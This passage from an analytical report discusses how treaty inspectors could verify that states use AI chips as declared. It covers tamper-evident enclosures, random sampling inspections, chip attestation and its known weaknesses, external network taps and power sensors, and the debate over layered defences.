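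Enclosures create practical problems. AI chips draw hundreds of watts, and the enclosure must let the heat out without letting a probe in. Engineers also need access for repairs. At the failure rate of nine GPUs in 2,000 a year, a site with 16,000 chips would have about 72 failures a year, and inspectors might have to witness each opening. If each chip's sensor raised one false alarm every ten years, the site would have more than four a day, and if every alarm erased a key, the authority would have to enrol those chips again. Sensors that need electricity also need a battery to keep working during a power cut. O'Gara and colleagues describe one alternative, in which the device derives its key from manufacturing variations in the enclosure. Opening the enclosure changes it enough that the key can't be recovered.

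Inspectors don't need to check every enclosure. If a fraction *f* of the chips show signs of tampering and inspectors pick *n* at random, the chance of finding at least one is approximately

P = 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

If the state has tampered with 1% of its chips, 300 checks give a 95% chance of finding one. Inspectors would need about 550 checks for the same chance of finding one of 544 altered chips among 100,000, the number of chips in Rahman's scenario of a run split across small sites. These figures assume that inspectors recognise tampering when they see it. To find changes inside the silicon, Baker and colleagues propose removing a sampled chip's layers and scanning them, which destroys the chip. At their price of $30,000 for an H100, 300 chips would cost $9 million, not counting the laboratories. Host states would presumably also send escorts with the inspectors, as they have for decades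 in nuclear arms control.

Binding the GPU's evidence to the processor's evidence is easier. Hashing both into one signed report stops an operator from pairing a genuine GPU report with an unrelated machine, but it doesn't help if the operator can forge the processor's signature. If a register recorded which processor belongs with which GPUs, a compromised processor could be used to falsify reports only from its own eight GPUs, and a state would have to compromise about 2,000 servers to falsify reports from 16,000 GPUs. This pairing is an inference from the protocols, and it would require the state to report every processor it replaced.

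Revocation works only after somebody has noticed a problem. It deals well with one leaked key, but if a flaw affected every chip of a model, the authority would have to either accept doubtful reports or reject millions of chips. Baker and colleagues note that makers typically can't fix a hardware vulnerability after manufacture.

The remaining option is to check the chips from outside. Baker and colleagues propose network taps, which record a random sample of the data that chips exchange, and sensors that measure power or heat. Trusted computers would then compare the recordings with the work the state declared. The inspecting state could get these devices from suppliers it trusts, which it can't do for the chips. The inspected state would fear that the devices were spying on it, so both sides would have to agree on a simple design, examine the finished devices and keep them off the internet.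 The equipment barely exists yet. Baker and colleagues list $4.1 million in research grants for one family of such devices in 2024.

### One layer among several, or a false comfort

Supporters of attestation do not claim that it is unbreakable. O'Gara and colleagues argue for defence in depth, in which a cheat must defeat several protections at once. Baker and colleagues see the chip as the best place to observe a computation, because taps and sensors give only indirect evidence of what it did. They also say existing features may prove secure enough despite their problems. Device security has improved in places. Breaking secure boot on an iPhone was common in the early 2010s, but publicly known methods now work only on phones that have not been updated for years. Attestation is also cheap for chips that already have it, and attacking 2,000 servers is riskier for a state than altering a spreadsheet.

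Sceptics point to how often such protections have failed. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own and AMD's confidential-computing and root-of-trust technologies, according to Baker and colleagues. One hardware security expert told them that researchers had broken every dedicated security module they had obtained. Makers also have a commercial reason to put speed first, since security features can slow a chip down or delay its release. Scher and Thiergart also doubt that existing chips are secure enough. A broken system may be worse than none if a cheating state's valid signature persuades an inspectorate to cancel its visits.

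The disagreement is largely about whether the layers fail independently. Suppose attestation misses a violation 30% of the time, and so do power readings. If the failures are unrelated, both miss it 9% of the time. If the same trick defeats both, both miss it 30% of the time. A power sensor that inspectors own and seal is a fairly independent check on a signed counter. Power readings that pass through the operator's software are not, and neither is a second certificate on a key that the maker has copied.

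The sceptics have the better argument when a treaty relies on attestation alone, particularly where the inspected state also controls the chip maker. Their objection is much weaker if the treaty uses signed reports to decide where inspectors go first but still sends them to some sites at random. A forged report can then hide a violation only until a random visit reaches the machine, and inspectors have reason to go sooner if a report contradicts an independent sensor.
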